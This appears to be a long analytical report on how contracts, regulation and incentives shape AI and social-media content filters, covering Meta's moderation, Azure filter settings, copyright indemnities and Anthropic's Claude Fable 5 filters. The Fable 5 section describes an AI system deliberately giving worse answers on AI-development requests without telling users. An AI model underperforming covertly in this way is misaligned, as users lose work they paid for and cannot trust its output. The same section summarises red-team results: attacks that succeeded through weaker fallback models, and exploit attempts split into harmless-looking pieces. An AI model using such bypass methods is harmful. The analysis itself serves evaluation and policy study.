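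Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* shows that prevalence on Facebook kept rising, from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, about three times the level before the change. Meta attributes the latest increase to real-world events, which is plausible because Instagram's figure also rose by 0.05 percentage points. The newest figures may not be fully comparable with the old ones, since Meta has begun using AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. Over the same six months, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement.

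In January, Meta announced a looser filtering threshold for billions of users as a free speech policy. No customer's contract or outsourcing firm's accuracy target seems to have played a part, which fits the view that reputation and politics can change a filter's strictness much more than contract terms do.

### The end of many outsourcing contracts

Many of the contracts that carried accuracy targets have since shrunk or ended. The outsourcing firm Telus laid off 2,062 workers in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended the contract under which they reviewed posts in six languages (The Straits Times, *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*, 2026). A minority union has asked a Spanish court to cancel the layoffs, arguing that they were retaliation for workers' legal claims, while the companies say the reasons were economic. TikTok has also cut moderation jobs in Europe, according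 to *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026), which describes hundreds of layoffs in Ireland and Spain as both companies turn to AI and move some of the work elsewhere.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors over the next few years and hand more enforcement to AI. It promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and to keep people in charge of the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Language models had already taken over about half of the requests for human review in 2025, and Meta plans to pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, though the company says its motive is quality.

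Meta reports that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Both would be improvements, but perhaps small ones. If humans were still right 92% of the time, as Cognizant's scores suggest, 13% fewer mistakes would raise accuracy to about 93%, still below the 95% target that Facebook once set for moderators earning $15 an hour. The comparison is rough, since Meta may now define a mistake differently.

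Some of Meta's staff dispute the improvement, telling the Guardian that the models miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. These counts are tiny beside Meta's millions of false positives, and they may have risen partly because more people knew where to report a takedown.

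The old scoring system may still affect moderation after the contracts end. Meta trained its models on human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder. If those reviewers had learned to predict their auditors' judgments, the models have learned to do the same, including any habit of leaving doubtful posts up.

### From reviewers to AI filters

An AI customer could score a safety filter the way Facebook scored Miguel, by auditing a random sample of its decisions. This would create the same problem as scoring a reviewer whose queue is mostly harmless, but in a much worse form. In the first section's example of a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, the strict setting makes 10,040 errors and is 99.0% accurate, while the loose one makes 1,149 and is 99.89% accurate. A filter that blocks nothing makes only 1,000 errors and is 99.9% accurate, so the customer would get the best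 score by switching the filter off. Separate limits for each kind of error, like those in email contracts, avoid this. A sample of 55 requests a week would also contain a harmful one only about once every four months.

A law that fined AI vendors for dangerous answers but never for unnecessary refusals would give them the same reason to be strict as Germany's NetzDG gave Facebook. The German experience suggests that the size of the effect would depend on how likely a fine was for each mistake, not just on the maximum fine.

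The comparison is weaker for speed and scale. Facebook's reviewers mostly judged posts that were already public, and users could appeal removals. An AI filter usually decides while someone waits for an answer, with no colleague to consult. If each of the 1,000 reviewers in Phoenix worked at Miguel's pace, they would make 1.5 million decisions a week, a number the imagined AI service would pass on its second day. One change to a filter's threshold also affects every request at once, while a reviewer's bad habit affects a few hundred posts a day.

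Human reviewers can lose their jobs for missing an accuracy target, but a target can affect a filter only through the engineers who train it and choose its threshold. Those engineers might tune the filter to suit the audit, much as reviewers learned to suit their auditors. But they can also run it on the same stored requests at ten thresholds and count how many harmful requests it allows and how many harmless ones it blocks, before any customer is affected. Facebook could not have done that with a thousand reviewers in Phoenix. Since engineers can do it with a filter, an AI contract could reasonably require this test before every change of threshold.

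## Approval for weaker filters and indemnities that require filters

A business that buys AI models from Microsoft can partly choose how strict its filters are, whereas Facebook's outsourcing firms had to be as strict as Facebook wanted. Any Azure OpenAI customer can loosen the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but needs Microsoft's approval to switch them off. Microsoft also promises to defend customers against copyright claims if they keep certain other filters on. This gives customers a clear contractual reason to keep those filters on, but a much weaker one to keep their harm filters strict.

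### What customers can change without approval

According to Microsoft, Azure by default blocks prompts and answers that its classifiers rate as medium or high severity. Any customer can set the filter to block low-severity text too, or to block only high-severity text.

The high setting blocks only high-severity text, so it lets a lot through. Microsoft classifies instructions for a violent act against a person and advice on how to self-harm as medium severity. High severity covers worse material, such as plans for a bombing or methods of suicide. A customer can therefore let instructions for an assault past the filter without seeking approval, though the model may still refuse to write them.

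Some customers may choose the wrong setting by accident. In its guardrails overview, Microsoft labels the low setting "Least restrictive" and the high setting "Most restrictive", but describes them as doing the opposite. The low setting is the strictest because it flags everything from low severity upwards. Microsoft repeats the labels in its guide to the harm categories. A company that trusted the labels and chose "Most restrictive" for a children's app would get the loosest filter available without approval.

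Customers can also loosen filtering when they build an agent, a system that uses other software to carry out tasks. An agent's filter settings completely replace those of the model it runs on. If the customer sets up checks only for the user's request and the final answer, Azure doesn't scan what the agent sends to other software or what that software returns.

Two other kinds of filter are on by default, but any customer can switch them off. One detects jailbreaks, prompts written to trick the model into breaking its rules. The other detects protected material, such as known song lyrics and code from public repositories. Microsoft warns that customers must leave some of these filters on to keep their copyright coverage.

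### Who can switch the harm filters off

Customers must apply to Microsoft to turn the harm filters partly or fully off. Under Microsoft's limited-access rules, only customers and partners that are managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can get approval. In December 2025, Microsoft's documentation added that customers could not become managed customers.

Microsoft extended the approval rule to "Guardrails for High-Risk Content" on 1 April 2026, according to its *Summary of Changes* (2026). The licensing consultancy SAMexpert points out in the April edition of its *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) that the contract doesn't define how these guardrails differ from ordinary content filtering. Microsoft's list of changes runs to 15 November 2026 and shows no later relaxation of the rule. The list may be incomplete, since the June edition of SAMexpert's update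 found several changes that Microsoft hadn't announced.

Under the approval rule, two companies with the same product and users can have different filtering options if only one has an account team. Reputation alone doesn't easily explain this difference. But an account team knows who the customer is and what it is building, so the rule may partly be a check on risk, much as Anthropic reserves its Mythos 5 model for vetted organisations.

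Another explanation follows from the cost model. Losing a large customer costs Microsoft far more than losing a startup, but a scandal over a harmful answer could be equally damaging whichever customer is involved. Microsoft therefore has more reason to loosen filters for large customers than for small ones, even if both would use the model in the same way.

### Complaints from customers

Posts on Microsoft's support forum show how the rule affects some smaller customers. Because the posts are complaints, we can't use them to estimate how often Azure wrongly blocks requests.

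In *Azure OpenAI*, Müller (2025) described a transcription service for doctors that was expanding to psychologists and psychiatrists. Azure kept blocking routine clinical notes, such as "no self-injury intentions", even after the company had adjusted its filters and requested an exception for self-harm. Müller warned that the company would have to switch providers.

Microsoft defines personal experiences of self-harm, including seeking professional help, as low severity, so the default setting should let them through. If the filter blocked these notes, the classifier probably overestimated their severity. Raising the threshold to high would help only if the classifier had rated them medium.

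A Microsoft forum moderator told Müller that Microsoft wouldn't remove all self-harm protection from its general service but supported narrow exceptions for tightly controlled clinical settings. Microsoft would expect safeguards such as verified clinicians, audit logs, patient consent and a signed agreement on handling health data. If the reply is accurate, a customer can get a looser filter by accepting more contractual duties.

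Rota (2026), in *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*, reported a similar problem with a public-health voicebot. The bot could answer "Are vaccines safe?", but Azure blocked "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" A volunteer on the forum attributed the block to a medical-misinformation filter, but Microsoft's documentation lists no such category. The hate filter covers disability, so it may have classified the question as an insult to autistic people, but this is only a guess because Rota didn't report which category triggered the block.

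In *Azure OpenAI API*, Bell (2026) describes working for a startup that handled sensitive data and had already set its filters to block only high-severity text. Azure still blocked one of the startup's prompts, even after the startup removed anything that a filter might misread. Microsoft then refused the startup's application for modified guardrails, giving "Unmanaged" as the reason.

Hussein (2025) describes in *Managed customers* receiving the same one-word reason, despite belonging to Microsoft's startup programme and having a customer manager. Hussein asked to remove the filter entirely because the model took an average of 50 seconds to start replying. The filter is unlikely to have caused most of that delay, but the approval rule prevented a customer from removing all filtering for the sake of speed.

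Some complaints about filters may be about the model instead. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters set to Lowest*, described refusals of ordinary requests such as booking a medical appointment. The reply was a polite refusal rather than a filter error, so it probably came from the model. A Microsoft moderator recommended applying to remove the filter, which might have made no difference. Moving to another Azure region reportedly solved the problem.

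### Copyright cover that depends on a filter

Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment is a promise to defend customers if someone sues them because a model's output copied protected work. In its Product Terms, Microsoft sets five conditions:

- The customer must not have disabled or evaded the content filters or other safety systems while producing the output.
- It must not use the output in a way that it should know is likely to infringe someone's rights.
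- It must have the right to use the material it put into the model.
- The claim must not be about trademarks.
- If the product has adjustable safety systems, the customer must also have taken the extra measures that Microsoft requires.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets out those extra measures. An application that writes text must have the protected-text and jailbreak filters switched on and set to block. An application that writes code must also block jailbreaks, but its protected-code filter can label a match instead of blocking it if the customer follows the licence for the code. Both kinds of application need a standing instruction telling the model not to infringe copyright. The customer must also test for copied content, deal with any significant copying and keep a report of the results. If the customer makes a claim, it must prove that it did all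 this.

Suppose the protected-text filter costs a publisher $60,000 a year in lost answers, and a copyright lawsuit would cost it $3 million. The filter is worth keeping on if the chance of a lawsuit without it is more than 2% a year. A company that summarises its own documents might reasonably switch the filter off, while one that writes song lyrics for customers probably shouldn't.

This condition affects whether the filters are on, but customers can't adjust how easily they are triggered. The protected-material filters have no severity setting, so Microsoft decides how closely a text must match before it counts as copied. Microsoft pays for the defence when a covered customer is sued, so it has a reason to make these filters stricter.

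The condition also gives customers a reason to keep a broader safety filter on. People can use jailbreaks to obtain dangerous instructions as well as song lyrics, so a customer who keeps the jailbreak filter on for copyright cover also gets some protection against other harms. One person on the forum advised Mujtaba to switch that filter off because it often blocked legitimate requests. A company that followed this advice for a text or code application would lose its copyright cover.

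### How other vendors' indemnities compare

OpenAI and Google also withdraw copyright cover from customers who don't use their filters, though the wording differs. The conditions below come from Microsoft's Product Terms, the 13 November update of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), and an undated copy of Google's clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

| Vendor | Conduct that ends the cover | Whose conduct counts |
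|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "disabled, evaded, disrupted, or interfered with" filters or other safety systems | The customer's |
| OpenAI | "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features | The customer's and its end users' |
| Google | "disregards, disables, or circumvents" citations, filters, instructions or other tools | The customer's, or Google's on the customer's instructions |

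OpenAI's condition is the broadest. A deployer can lose its indemnity if it doesn't use an optional feature or if one of its end users ignores a restriction. The word "relevant" probably limits the condition to features that help prevent copying, but OpenAI doesn't define it.

OpenAI's indemnity also doesn't apply if the customer modified the output or used it with another company's products, as many deployers routinely do. A deployer that has lost its protection this way gains nothing under the indemnity by keeping the filters on, so a narrower indemnity can give customers less reason to filter.

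Google's clause might allow it to withdraw cover from customers who accepted its own default settings. Google's configurable harm filters are off by default in recent Gemini models, and Gemini was among the models that its indemnity covered in April 2026, according to Google Cloud (2026). A customer who leaves those filters off has arguably disregarded them, though it would be strange for Google to withdraw cover for that reason.

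AWS's service terms in 2025 had a similar exclusion for customers who didn't use its filters and other tools. The copyright indemnity in Anthropic's commercial terms that year excluded claims arising from the customer's own inputs, changes to the output, or uses that the customer should have known would infringe, but the exclusions did not mention filters. Anthropic controls its main safety classifiers, so its customers have less to switch off and it has less need for an exclusion like AWS's.

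Copyright terms might also discourage customers from loosening harm filters. Microsoft's first condition refers to content filters in general. If an approved customer switched off the violence filter and the model then copied a news article, Microsoft could argue that the customer had lost its indemnity by disabling a filter. The customer could reply that Microsoft had approved the change and that its list of required measures doesn't include the violence filter.

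The same doubt arises in Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for office workers. Users can turn off harmful-content protection within a conversation if their administrator allows it. A cautious company lawyer might advise against allowing it until Microsoft clarified how it affects the copyright indemnity. But raising a filter's threshold from medium to high leaves the filter on, so the customer would probably keep its indemnity.

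### Who pays when someone is hurt

These indemnities cover intellectual property claims, not injuries. If a deployer's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and the user sues, the deployer usually has to defend itself. It can try to recover its losses from the vendor, but the contract will probably cap the vendor's liability, commonly at the amount the deployer paid in the previous 12 months. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits.

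A company that pays $200,000 a month could therefore recover at most $2.4 million. If a court ordered it to pay an injured user $10 million, it would have to cover the other $7.6 million itself, even if the vendor was entirely to blame. Vendors often exempt their copyright indemnity from the cap, so a vendor can owe its customer more for a copyright claim than for a serious injury.

The cap gives the vendor a reason to loosen its filters, but it also gives the deployer a reason to be stricter, because the deployer bears more of the cost when a filter misses harmful content. On Azure the deployer chooses the harm threshold, so the cap should make the filter stricter overall if the deployer has considered the risk.

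For dangerous uses, Microsoft shifts even more of the cost to the customer. Its Product Terms define a high-risk use as one in which an error or interruption in the service could lead to death, serious injury or damage to property or the environment. The customer must cover Microsoft's damages and legal costs from any resulting claim, even if the claim is that Microsoft was negligent, and there is no cap on what the customer owes. If the injured user sued Microsoft for the $10 million instead, the company paying $200,000 a month could owe the whole amount plus Microsoft's legal fees.

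This gives customers a strong reason to be careful, but a stricter filter isn't always safer. In psychiatry, a filter could contribute to a death by missing a message that encourages suicide, or by blocking a clinical note about a patient's suicidal thoughts, because the next doctor might never see it.

The customer's promise also protects Microsoft only up to the amount the customer can pay. If a startup with $1 million faced a $10 million claim, Microsoft would bear most of the loss. This may be another reason to reserve unfiltered access for managed customers, who are probably larger on average, though Microsoft doesn't give this reason in its access rules.

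Some model makers also get protection from deployers. Microsoft's model-specific terms require customers who use Meta's Llama models through Azure to indemnify Meta against any third-party claim related to that use. SAMexpert (2026) reported that in January 2026 the terms for Black Forest Labs' image models required deployers to filter content. In June, Microsoft moved such terms from its main contract to a documentation page. SAMexpert warns that Microsoft can change that page at any time without formal notice, so a deployer's duty to filter could change without the deployer noticing.

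### Insurance that no longer covers AI

A deployer's general liability insurance may not pay for losses above the cap. Verisk, a company that drafts standard insurance wording, has written exclusions for generative AI that American insurers have been able to add to their policies since January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. A narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

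The exclusions remove the same cover from a company with an excellent filter as from a company with none, so the insurer doesn't reward good filtering. But the company now has to pay for any injury itself, which raises the cost of a miss and gives it a reason to filter more strictly.

That reason is weaker for a company with few assets. If it has $1 million, a $1 million judgment and a $10 million judgment will both bankrupt it, so the extra $9 million doesn't affect its decision. Without insurance, the victim may get very little, and there is no insurer to demand safeguards, so nobody outside the company checks the filter.

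Specialist insurers could fill part of this gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, links its insurance to a standard that includes independent testing of AI products. An insurer that tested for both misses and wrong blocks, and based its premium on the results, would reward a more accurate filter more directly than any of the contracts described so far. An insurer that tested only for misses would reward a stricter filter.

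### Raine v. OpenAI

A liability cap in a business contract doesn't bind someone who isn't a party to it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods with him. They had no enterprise contract with OpenAI, so the caps it negotiates with business customers could not limit their claim.

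The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, but that OpenAI never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. If these figures are right, the classifier detected the danger repeatedly, even at a threshold of 0.9. A stricter threshold would have achieved little, because OpenAI hadn't set up an effective response to high scores.

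OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Raine had broken its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and by getting around its safeguards. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and it also cited the limit on liability in its consumer terms. No court had ruled on these arguments by the end of 2025, so the family's account remained an allegation.

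OpenAI became stricter after the lawsuit. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls and said it would send some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT fairly restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and planned to relax the restrictions for adults. The lawsuit may have prompted the changes, but the publicity, pressure from regulators, or OpenAI's own concern for its users could also explain them.

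### Why copyright filters may be stricter than harm filters

An Azure customer that switches off the protected-text filter loses its copyright cover, and Microsoft can check the setting if the customer makes a claim. A customer that raises the violence threshold from medium to high probably keeps all its contractual benefits, including the uptime guarantee and copyright cover, and its users run into fewer wrong blocks. The risk of an injury claim rises, but most customers will never face one, and many may not have read the clause that makes them pay for it.

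Contracts therefore probably make deployers' copyright filters stricter than their harm filters. The approval rule stops most customers from going below the high-only setting, but it gives them no reason to stay at the stricter medium setting. Uncapped indemnities and insurance exclusions do, mainly for customers that are large enough to pay a judgment and work in a field such as medicine, where an injury is easy to imagine. Liability caps push vendors towards looser harm filters, though people outside the contract can still sue them.

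The evidence for this is thin because vendors don't publish their customers' settings. Bell and Mujtaba had both moved harm filters to high-only, which fits the argument, but people with strict filters and no problems don't post on support forums. Microsoft could test the argument with its own records. Copyright cover requires customers to block copied text but lets them label copied code instead. If customers choose settings to keep the cover, far more of them should have chosen labelling for code than for text. Some of that difference would have another cause, since programmers can use labelled code by following its licence, while a label on copied song lyrics doesn't give anyone permission to publish them.

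## Claude Fable 5 and its changing filters, June to November 2026

Anthropic sets Claude Fable 5's main filters itself, so a business that buys the model can't choose a threshold as an Azure customer can. Anthropic has published dates and reasons for most of the filter changes it made between the launch on 9 June 2026 and the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It tightened the cybersecurity filter after the US government intervened, and later loosened several filters after customers had complained and it had retrained them. It didn't mention an uptime guarantee as a reason for any of these changes.

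### A coarse filter for an early launch

Anthropic launched two versions of one model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity filters lifted, and only a small group of organisations that defend important software could use it. If a filter flagged a Fable 5 request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice.

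Anthropic said that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, because it had tuned them cautiously so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". A filter that stops almost every biology question is quicker to build than one that distinguishes questions about vaccines from questions about weapons. Anthropic later said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. The wish to launch early therefore seems to have made the biology filter stricter.

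The 5% figure is a share of sessions, and one session can contain many requests. If a typical session had 20 requests and each flagged session had one flag, the filters would have acted on about 0.25% of requests. The first version of Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers had an error rate of 0.38% on harmless requests, and its two-stage successor had a rate of 0.05%. These rates aren't directly comparable to the 5%, because the 5% includes correct flags and Anthropic's earlier biology filters covered a much narrower range of requests.

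Computation probably wasn't what limited Anthropic. It modelled the cyber filter for the next version, Fable 5.1, on these classifiers, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). If the new filter needs about as little computation as the two-stage one, which added only about 1%, the main drawback of strictness is that the filter flags harmless requests.

The filters also affected some users more heavily than the 5% average suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent evaluators tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and that it scored 93.18% and ranked second. When the evaluators counted refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. This drop means that the filters blocked roughly two in five questions, even though the questions came from a well-known test rather than from would-be attackers.

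Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, shows a smaller effect. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks where the filters diverted work to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the filters intervened in about 15% of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher, at 24.0%.

A buyer can't assume such results will last. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test that used multiple-choice exam questions, warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model. Anthropic did this in July, so a company that measured the filter in June would have had to measure it again.

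### A refusal that looks like a success

Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API don't get an automatic switch to another model when the filter stops a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, unless they have set up a fallback, a request stopped at the start returns an empty reply with HTTP 200, the ordinary success code, and a "refusal" marker. The reply usually also names a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". A refused request in a batch is reported as "succeeded". Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates will miss these refusals. An uptime guarantee that counts only server errors would not count them either.

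A developer can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one. The answer then comes back in the same call, though more slowly, because the user also waits for the attempt that the filter stopped. After a fallback, Anthropic normally sends the rest of that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals, but one mistaken flag can downgrade many harmless requests. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the refusal, so a false positive at busy times can leave the user without an answer.

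Anthropic apparently charged nothing at launch for a request refused before any output. By September it was charging for such refusals in three categories: biology, frontier AI development, and requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning. Cyber refusals remained free. Anthropic said the charges were meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and said it had measured few false positives in those three categories. If a filter stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the output so far, whatever the category.

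The table shows the charge for a request with 100,000 tokens of input, such as a long coding session, at Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. It excludes discounts for text the model has already processed.

| When the filter acts | Charge for the Fable 5 request |
|---|---|
| Cyber filter, before any output | $0 |
| Biology filter, before any output | $1.00 |
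| Any filter, after 2,000 tokens of output | $1.10 |

If another model then answers, the customer also pays for that answer, minus a credit for the cost of loading the conversation into the second model's cache.

In the cost model, charging for a wrong block lowers c, because the vendor earns something from its mistake. Anthropic's rule partly corrects for this by leaving refusals free in categories where the filter makes more mistakes. Anthropic has a slight financial reason to make the cyber filter more accurate, since it could then charge for cyber refusals. But customers have to trust Anthropic's measurements, and Anthropic doesn't say in its documentation how few false positives count as "low".

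### How fallback changes the best threshold

Because a mistaken fallback does less damage than a mistaken refusal, a vendor that uses fallback has a good reason to set a lower threshold. A malicious user may still get some help, though less than the stronger model would give. Let k be the cost of a mistaken fallback as a share of the cost of a mistaken refusal, and let r be the share of the harm that remains when the weaker model answers. The vendor should then divert a request when its probability of being harmful is above

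k × c / (k × c + (1 − r) × m)

Suppose again that a miss is 90 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Without fallback, the best threshold for refusing a request is about a 1.1% chance that it is harmful. If a mistaken fallback is a tenth as bad as a mistaken refusal, and the weaker model can do no harm, the threshold falls to about 0.11%. The vendor could then reasonably divert a request that was 99.8% likely to be harmless. If falling back to the weaker model prevents only half of the harm, the threshold is about 0.22%.

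The remaining harm is hard to estimate, but it isn't zero. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, collects results from Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 with its production filters switched on. The tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while it works. Against the stronger of two automated attackers, the filters sent 64% of requests to a weaker model. Every successful attack came from that model's answers, and none came from the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 produced. In a test where the model operated a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks also involved a fallback to a weaker model.

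The test doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the diverted requests, which probably included the most dangerous ones. In Anthropic's alignment tests, which give a more direct comparison, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Refusing every flagged request would prevent this, but many more users with legitimate requests would get no answer.

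### Hidden limits on AI development work

Fable 5 also launched with a filter for frontier AI development, such as designing the systems that train large models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic described interventions that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on such requests. At first, the filter did this without telling users, instead of refusing the requests or sending them to Opus.

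Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have received a deliberately worse answer. AI companies probably send more than average, which would lower that share, but the effect on a few customers could still have been serious.

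A hidden limit also removes the usual checks on false positives. Customers pay the full price and see what looks like a normal, successful response, so they don't know to count the mistakes, complain about them or try another model. The vendor therefore loses almost nothing from a false positive until customers find out.

Researchers and developers found out about the limits immediately because Anthropic had described them in its system card. They accused the company of "secret sabotage", Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch, telling WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", as Willison noted. It kept the filter but made it visible, with flagged requests falling back to an Opus model.

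Anthropic said that visible safeguards would mean more false positives. This may be because people who can see when a filter triggers can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so the filter has to block more requests near the boundary, including harmless ones. If so, the backlash made Anthropic more open about the filter but also made the filter stricter. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category. By September, the category was one of three for which Anthropic reported few false positives, so any increase was probably small or temporary.

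This filter also enforces Anthropic's existing contractual ban on customers using Claude to develop competing models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, enforcing the ban through classifiers avoids helping the developers most willing to break it. Anthropic's stated concern is that other companies might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. But the ban also protects its business, and a heading in the same document refers to the original limits as "competitive use safeguards". Both motives would produce the same filter, so we can't infer from the filter which mattered more.

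### Nineteen days without the model

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Customers who bought it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft waited longer.

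Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers and doesn't connect it with the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that Opus 4.8 and other weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, what the filter let through added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

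Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report. The company says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. That makes the suspension harder to explain as a response to a poor filter, but Anthropic doesn't give the government's reasoning.

To bring the model back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. According to paddo, some users concluded in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. BridgeBench, an outside testing group, showed within a day that the model hadn't changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

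Government pressure was clearly the main cause of the July change. Anthropic's explanation and the timing both support this, and customers had no reason to ask for more false alarms. The episode also reverses the usual conflict between availability and safety, because a request that got past the filters led to a government order that took the service down for 19 days, more downtime than a 99.9% uptime commitment allows in 50 years. A vendor that fears another such order has a strong reason to keep its filters strict, even if it cares only about availability.

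Anthropic had already built a large "safety margin" into the cyber filter, deliberately blocking requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones got through. With this margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only harmless material, and Anthropic argued that this was all the Amazon technique had done.

After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale is based on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first of these. If governments adopted such a scale, a minor bypass would be less likely to shut down a service, and vendors might be able to use narrower margins.

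### Fewer biology fallbacks

The August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly affected ordinary questions about health and education. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology filter should catch, consulted experts inside and outside the company, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. Users could ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

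Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August it said that the update had reduced all biology fallbacks across its products by that much in testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from 1 September, applies the figure only to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. If the first description is right, and the new filter still caught everything it was supposed to, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were mistakes under the new rules. We can't work out that share from the second description.

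A better classifier is the best-supported cause of this change. Anthropic explains the retraining and says it checked that the filter still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. Customers' complaints may have sped up the work, but they can't have started it, because Anthropic had already promised at the model's launch to narrow the filter. Anthropic also cited a US intelligence assessment of biological threats to explain why it kept blocking dual-use research. This suggests that Anthropic shares the government's concern about these threats, but not that the government set the new boundary.

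### A wider margin and fewer mistakes

With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic widened the cyber filter's safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, but still reported fewer false positives. Anthropic also made the classifier better at recognising clearly harmless work and allowed some requests it used to block, either of which can keep a wider margin from causing more mistakes overall.

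Cyber false positives reportedly fell by 60%. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its filters still blocked requests to write exploits, attack a network to test its defences, or search compiled programs for flaws. The classifier also seems to have become more accurate, because it flagged fewer defensive tasks, such as fixing known flaws, that Anthropic had never meant to forbid.

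The filter doesn't appear to have become easier to defeat in the areas it still covered. Fable 5.1 resisted Anthropic's automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 had. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to produce working exploits. It never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it succeeded by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and having a second, weaker model supply the critical steps.

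The 60% figure is hard to interpret because the system card defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is "not intended to block". That definition might exclude harmless requests inside the deliberate safety margin, although Anthropic had called exactly such requests false positives in August. Anthropic also said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, would see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. This second figure avoids the problem because it counts all interventions, whether or not they were mistakes.

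Anthropic compared the new filter with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably included the classifier it had added in July. Some of the improvement may therefore have undone the damage from that classifier. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 also produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic doesn't say how many fewer.

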